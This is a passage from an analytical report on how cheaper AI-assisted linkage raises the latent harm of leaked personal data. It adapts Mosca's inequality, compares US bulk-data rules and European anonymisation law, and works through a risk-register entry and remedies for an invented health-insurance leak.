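The ready-to-use decoys show how much criminal activity has grown in general. Dividing by that growth leaves a 5-fold increase for the split records and about an 8-fold increase for the buried ones. The 8-fold figure is unreliable because it starts from only two approaches, so researchers would need many more buried decoys.

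A rise of this sort would show that criminals were doing more work on each leak, but not that they were using AI. They might have better ordinary software, or someone might have joined the files and shared the result, as happened with the AT&T data. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by writing some of the split records in two different scripts. In tests, ordinary linkage software did very badly on such names, while language models did much better. If approaches to those decoys also rose sharply, and no joined copy was in circulation, AI would be the most likely explanation.

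The invented people would need some presence on the web, or a careful criminal might notice that they were fake. Their addresses and identity numbers must not belong to anyone real, and banks would have to agree in advance to flag applications in the invented names. The method also detects only people who act on what they find, so it would miss someone who only looked up an invented party member in the activist's search service.

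## Entering leaked data in a risk assessment

Decoys detect misuse only once it has begun. Banks, regulators and AI developers have to decide earlier which leaks to worry about. Many organisations do this with a risk register, a list of possible harms with estimates of how likely and how bad each one is. A breached company may enter a leak as an incident and close the entry a few months later, even though copies of the data are still circulating.

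A threat model should list the stockpile of stolen files among the attacker's resources, alongside her skill and budget. A developer who leaves it out can badly underestimate what the AI model adds, as in the four-arm example. Risk registers have no standard way to record a stockpile, but cryptographers, American security officials and European privacy regulators have each dealt with part of the problem.

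### Harvest now, decrypt later

Spies can copy encrypted messages that they can't read and keep them until they have a computer that can. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and it closely resembles latent harm. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and even sooner if their data must stay confidential for a long time. Mosca's inequality expresses this as a rule. Data is at risk if:

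*x + y > z*

Here *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the organisation needs to change its encryption, and *z* is how many years remain before someone can break the old encryption. Suppose *y* is 5 and *z* is 15. A medical record that must stay secret for 40 years is at risk, because 40 + 5 is more than 15. A card number that expires in four years is safe, because 4 + 5 is only 9, but it would be at risk too if AI brought *z* down to 8.

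Two announcements in the same week raised the possibility that AI is reducing *z*. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published AI-generated research on a theoretical quantum attack against lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. The American standards agency NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards, but told organisations to move to them faster. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI was advancing so quickly.

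The other announcement concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December, American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's published research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's technology chief didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer, so outsiders can't calculate a new *z*.

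The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems but stressed that it wasn't optional. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their transition immediately, noting that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

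These officials are planning around a stockpile that nobody is known to be able to read, and a register could treat leaked data in the same way. Most leaked data is already readable, so *z* becomes the number of years until exploiting a record costs less than it yields. If the cost is *c*, the expected gain is *g* and the cost falls by a share *d* each year:

*z = ln(c ÷ g) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − d))*

For the clinic's thief, the cost is $60 and the gain is $5. Assuming the cost falls by 40 per cent a year, *z* is 4.9 years.

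The rest of the inequality must also change, because better encryption can't protect a file that a thief has already copied. A secret such as the accountant's appointment is at risk if *x* is greater than *z*, meaning the secret will still matter when exploiting it becomes profitable. An identity number is at risk if *y* is greater than *z*, where *y* is now the time institutions need to replace the number or stop relying on it. Encrypted files in a leak also belong in the register, with no present value but with a review date.

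### American limits on bulk data

American law already treats AI as a reason to control large sets of personal data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule in force since April 2025, bans or restricts deals that would give certain countries, including China, access to such data. The department argues that AI and big-data analysis increase the threat from this access. It cites a 2020 intelligence assessment that China would be able to use foreigners' personal data to automatically choose targets for propaganda or censorship.

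The Department of Justice press release *Justice Department Issues Final Rule Addressing Threat Posed by Foreign Adversaries' Access* describes a case much like the clinic example. A foreign government could use AI with several unrelated datasets to find people whose links to the U.S. government no single dataset would reveal, and then target them for espionage or blackmail.

The rule applies once a deal involves enough people or devices, and the threshold depends on the type of data. CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205* reproduces the thresholds, including more than 100 people for human genomic data, more than 1,000 people for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and more than 1,000 devices for precise location. Deals between the same two parties count together over 12 months, so a company can't avoid the rule by selling 1,500 people's fingerprints in ten batches of 150. When proposing the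 thresholds, the department rated each type of data on characteristics such as how easily a person could change it and how much processing it needed.

A register could likewise count people by type of data, without waiting for proof of losses. But the rule includes no figure for how much AI adds to the harm. In one of its main examples, journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials. The department doesn't attribute this to AI, and location points are orderly data that ordinary software handles well. The rule also covers only commercial deals, so it doesn't apply to a government that downloads a stolen file.

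### What an intruder is reasonably likely to do

European and British privacy law comes closest to a test of how much money and effort it takes to exploit a record. The law doesn't cover anonymous data, and data counts as anonymous only if nobody relevant can identify the people in it by means "reasonably likely to be used". That likelihood depends on the cost and time required, the available technology and how that technology is developing. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office explains in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that the cheaper and more feasible a method becomes, the more likely an organisation should consider its use.

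The ICO tells organisations to imagine a motivated intruder, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and has access to ordinary resources such as libraries, church records and AI chatbots. It also gives an example of how the risk of identification can change over time. A public authority released statistics about a programme's participants for three years, then refused in the fourth. By then there were fewer participants, media reports had revealed more about them, and a high-profile event had given people a reason to try to identify them.

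The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, goes into more detail in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It considers a re-identified record's value relevant to the extent that it offsets the cost and effort of re-identification, which is close to the threshold rule. It also warns against assuming that nobody is motivated to re-identify records, because motives are hard to assess and can change. Organisations can normally assume that people will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as gains that outweigh the costs and risks of a crime.

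Suppose a hospital publishes records without names, and the cost of identifying each patient later falls from $60 to $2. Under this approach, the data could become personal again even though the file hasn't changed, and the hospital would be accountable for how it handled the data from then on. The EDPB therefore recommends periodic reassessment. It lists cost as a factor but doesn't set a threshold. The legal test also only determines whether the data is personal, while a risk register needs an estimate of the harm.

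The law may also change. IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* says the guidelines are a draft that was open for comment until October. The National Law Review describes a European Commission proposal under which data would not become personal for its holder just because a later recipient could identify someone. The EDPB objects that this goes beyond what Europe's highest court has accepted. A register should still consider later recipients, because leaked data nearly always reaches people it was never meant for.

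### A proposed entry

The proposed entry combines these approaches. It counts people and lasting data fields, as the American rule does, and records the cost of exploitation, as privacy law does. The expected future cost corresponds to Mosca's *z*. The example is an invented leak of 5 million health-insurance records, with losses estimated over three years.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | A membership table, and scanned letters about treatment |
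| People affected | 4 million, of whom 3 million have a name, birth date and national identifier on file |
| Fields that don't expire | Birth date, national identifier, medical history |
| Ease of linking | Table: easy with ordinary software. Letters: hard without AI, because the names appear only in the text |
| Cost per record | $12 with 2021 tools, $2 now, about $1.10 in three years |
| Likely actors | Fraudsters, extortionists, foreign intelligence agencies, people who know a patient |
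| Controls in place | Some lenders check official records; commercial models refuse some requests; open models run unmonitored |
| Review if | Another leak contains the same member numbers, the cost falls below $1, or a large lender stops checking official records |
| Fraud losses | $1.5 million to $30 million, with a central estimate of $6 million |
| Share due to AI since 2021 | 60 to 90 per cent |
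| Share due to the newest model | 4 to 40 per cent |
| Harm without a price | 600,000 people have letters that describe their treatment |

The expected cost depends on which part of the work gets cheaper. Half of today's $2 is model fees and half is the thief's time. If fees fall ninefold in three years, as assumed in the entry, the total drops to about $1.10. Even a 900-fold fall would leave it at about $1.00. A model that could do the work without the thief's help would therefore matter more than any further fall in fees, and should also prompt a review.

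The loss estimate uses the same chain as the synthetic identity example. In the central case, thieves use the details of 1 per cent of the 3 million people to make 30,000 applications. Lenders accept 4 per cent of these, or 1,200, and lose $5,000 on each, for a total of $6 million. The low and high cases and each change of tools alter only the share of people whose details thieves use.

| Losses over three years | Low | Central | High |
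|---|---|---|---|
| With 2021 tools | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| With today's free models | $1.44 million | $4.8 million | $18 million |
| With the newest model as well | $1.5 million | $6 million | $30 million |
| Share due to AI since 2021 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Share due to the newest model | 4% | 20% | 40% |

Each share is the loss that would not have happened without the tool, divided by the total loss. In the central case, AI since 2021 accounts for $4.5 million of the $6 million, and the newest model for $1.2 million.

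The estimates of total losses differ 20-fold, but AI's share varies only between 60 and 90 per cent. An organisation may therefore know roughly what share of the harm is due to AI long before it knows the total. These figures come from scenarios, though, and the real uncertainty about either could be wider.

Even the high estimate is far below the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, so one leak of this kind wouldn't meet it. To find out whether leaked data matters on that scale, an assessor would have to add up many entries.

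### Blame and double counting

Adding up the register's entries can count the same harm more than once. In the example, suppose that the same details about 2.1 million of the 3 million people had already leaked. The register should count those people's expected losses once, however many files they appear in. At $2 a person ($6 million ÷ 3 million), this leak adds $1.8 million for the other 900,000 people. The entry should give both figures, because $6 million is the expected loss from thieves using the file and $1.8 million is the amount the leak adds to the total.

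The shares of different causes can overlap too, as they do for the model and the stolen files in the four-arm example. If a regulator needs shares that add up to the total increase, a standard method is the Shapley value, which averages what a cause adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The model adds 4 profiles if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, an average of 42. The files add 8 or 84, an average of 46, and the two averages sum to the total increase of 88. But a developer deciding whether to withdraw the model should use 80, because withdrawing it would prevent that many profiles.

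The register is meant to show what would change the amount of harm, and several things can do that at once. An AI developer's contribution can therefore belong in it even when the blame lies, as it often does, with the thief or the company that failed to protect the data. Privacy law already reasons this way about identification. The EDPB gives the example of a business partner that couldn't re-identify people itself but could easily hire someone who could, and it tells the organisation sharing the data to consider that whole chain. This is a test of whether data is personal, so it doesn't make everyone in the chain liable for a crime.

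Another objection is that every cheap general tool would qualify for the register. Spreadsheets and search engines also help thieves, and nobody lists them as dangers. Most of these tools' effect is already in the 2021 baseline, so an entry would show only what a new version adds. A register could also list a tool separately only if it accounts for a minimum share of the harm from a leak, such as 10 per cent. The newest model would meet that minimum in the central case, where it accounts for 20 per cent, but not in the low case, where it accounts for 4 per cent.

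The objection is a stronger argument against restricting tools than against counting them. A model that reads scanned insurance letters for a thief also reads them for patients, doctors and fraud investigators, and the entry doesn't include those benefits. Assessors should therefore respond to a high share by comparing remedies rather than automatically restricting the tools.

Having one model refuse requests may achieve little if its users can switch to an open-weight model. The low case in the example is close to this. Free models there are nearly as good as the newest one, so refusals by the newest model would prevent only $60,000 of losses. That is a good reason to doubt this remedy, but the leak would still be more dangerous than it was in 2021. If the newest model has a temporary lead, its refusals can still prevent some losses until free models catch up. Suppose that takes six months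 and losses are spread evenly over the three years. In the central case, refusals would then prevent $200,000 of losses instead of $1.2 million.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the central case, in which thieves would otherwise take $6 million. The figures exclude the cost of the remedies and assume that each one works as described below.

| Remedy | Fraud losses prevented | Protects people whose letters leaked? |
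|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the newest model | $0.2–1.2 million | Only until other models can read the letters as well |
| Monitoring of commercial models | $0.75 million | In some cases |
| Replacing identifiers | $3 million | No |
| Ending identity checks based on personal facts | $5.7 million | No |
| Deleting data after the leak | None | No |

The monitoring figure assumes that a third of the $4.5 million due to AI involves models that companies run themselves, and that monitoring stops half of that third. The figure would be lower if banned users moved to open models. Monitoring also produces evidence about who is using leaked data, which would improve the next estimate.

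Replacing identifiers prevents $3 million in losses if half the people get a new number before a thief uses the old one. Since losses average only $2 a person, this leak alone probably wouldn't justify the expense of issuing 3 million new numbers. The case for replacement is stronger if the same numbers appear in other leaks, because one new number protects a person against all of them. But replacement could take years, and it won't prevent losses from numbers thieves have already used.

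To end identity checks based on personal facts, lenders would stop accepting a name, birth date and identifier as proof of identity. If this cuts the share of fraudulent applications that pass from 4 to 0.2 per cent, losses fall to $300,000. It is the most effective remedy in this example, and it doesn't depend on restricting AI, even though AI is responsible for three-quarters of the losses. It works equally well whether a thief uses the newest model, an open model or no model, and it also protects people whose data leaked elsewhere. However, lenders would need another way to check identity, and any new check will wrongly reject some honest customers.

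None of this would help the 600,000 people whose letters describe their treatment. A new identity number doesn't change a diagnosis, and an extortionist or a curious neighbour doesn't have to get past a lender's checks. If the register recorded only financial losses, these people would hardly affect the choice of remedy, so it needs a separate line for them.

Deleting the insurer's own copy after the leak does not remove the copies already in circulation. The ICO warns that even an organisation that published data deliberately will find it almost impossible to retract. Deletion protects people from a leak only if it happens beforehand. If 40 per cent of the 3 million people had left the insurer years earlier and it had deleted their records then, expected fraud losses would have been $2.4 million lower, and no one could have read those people's letters, with or without AI.
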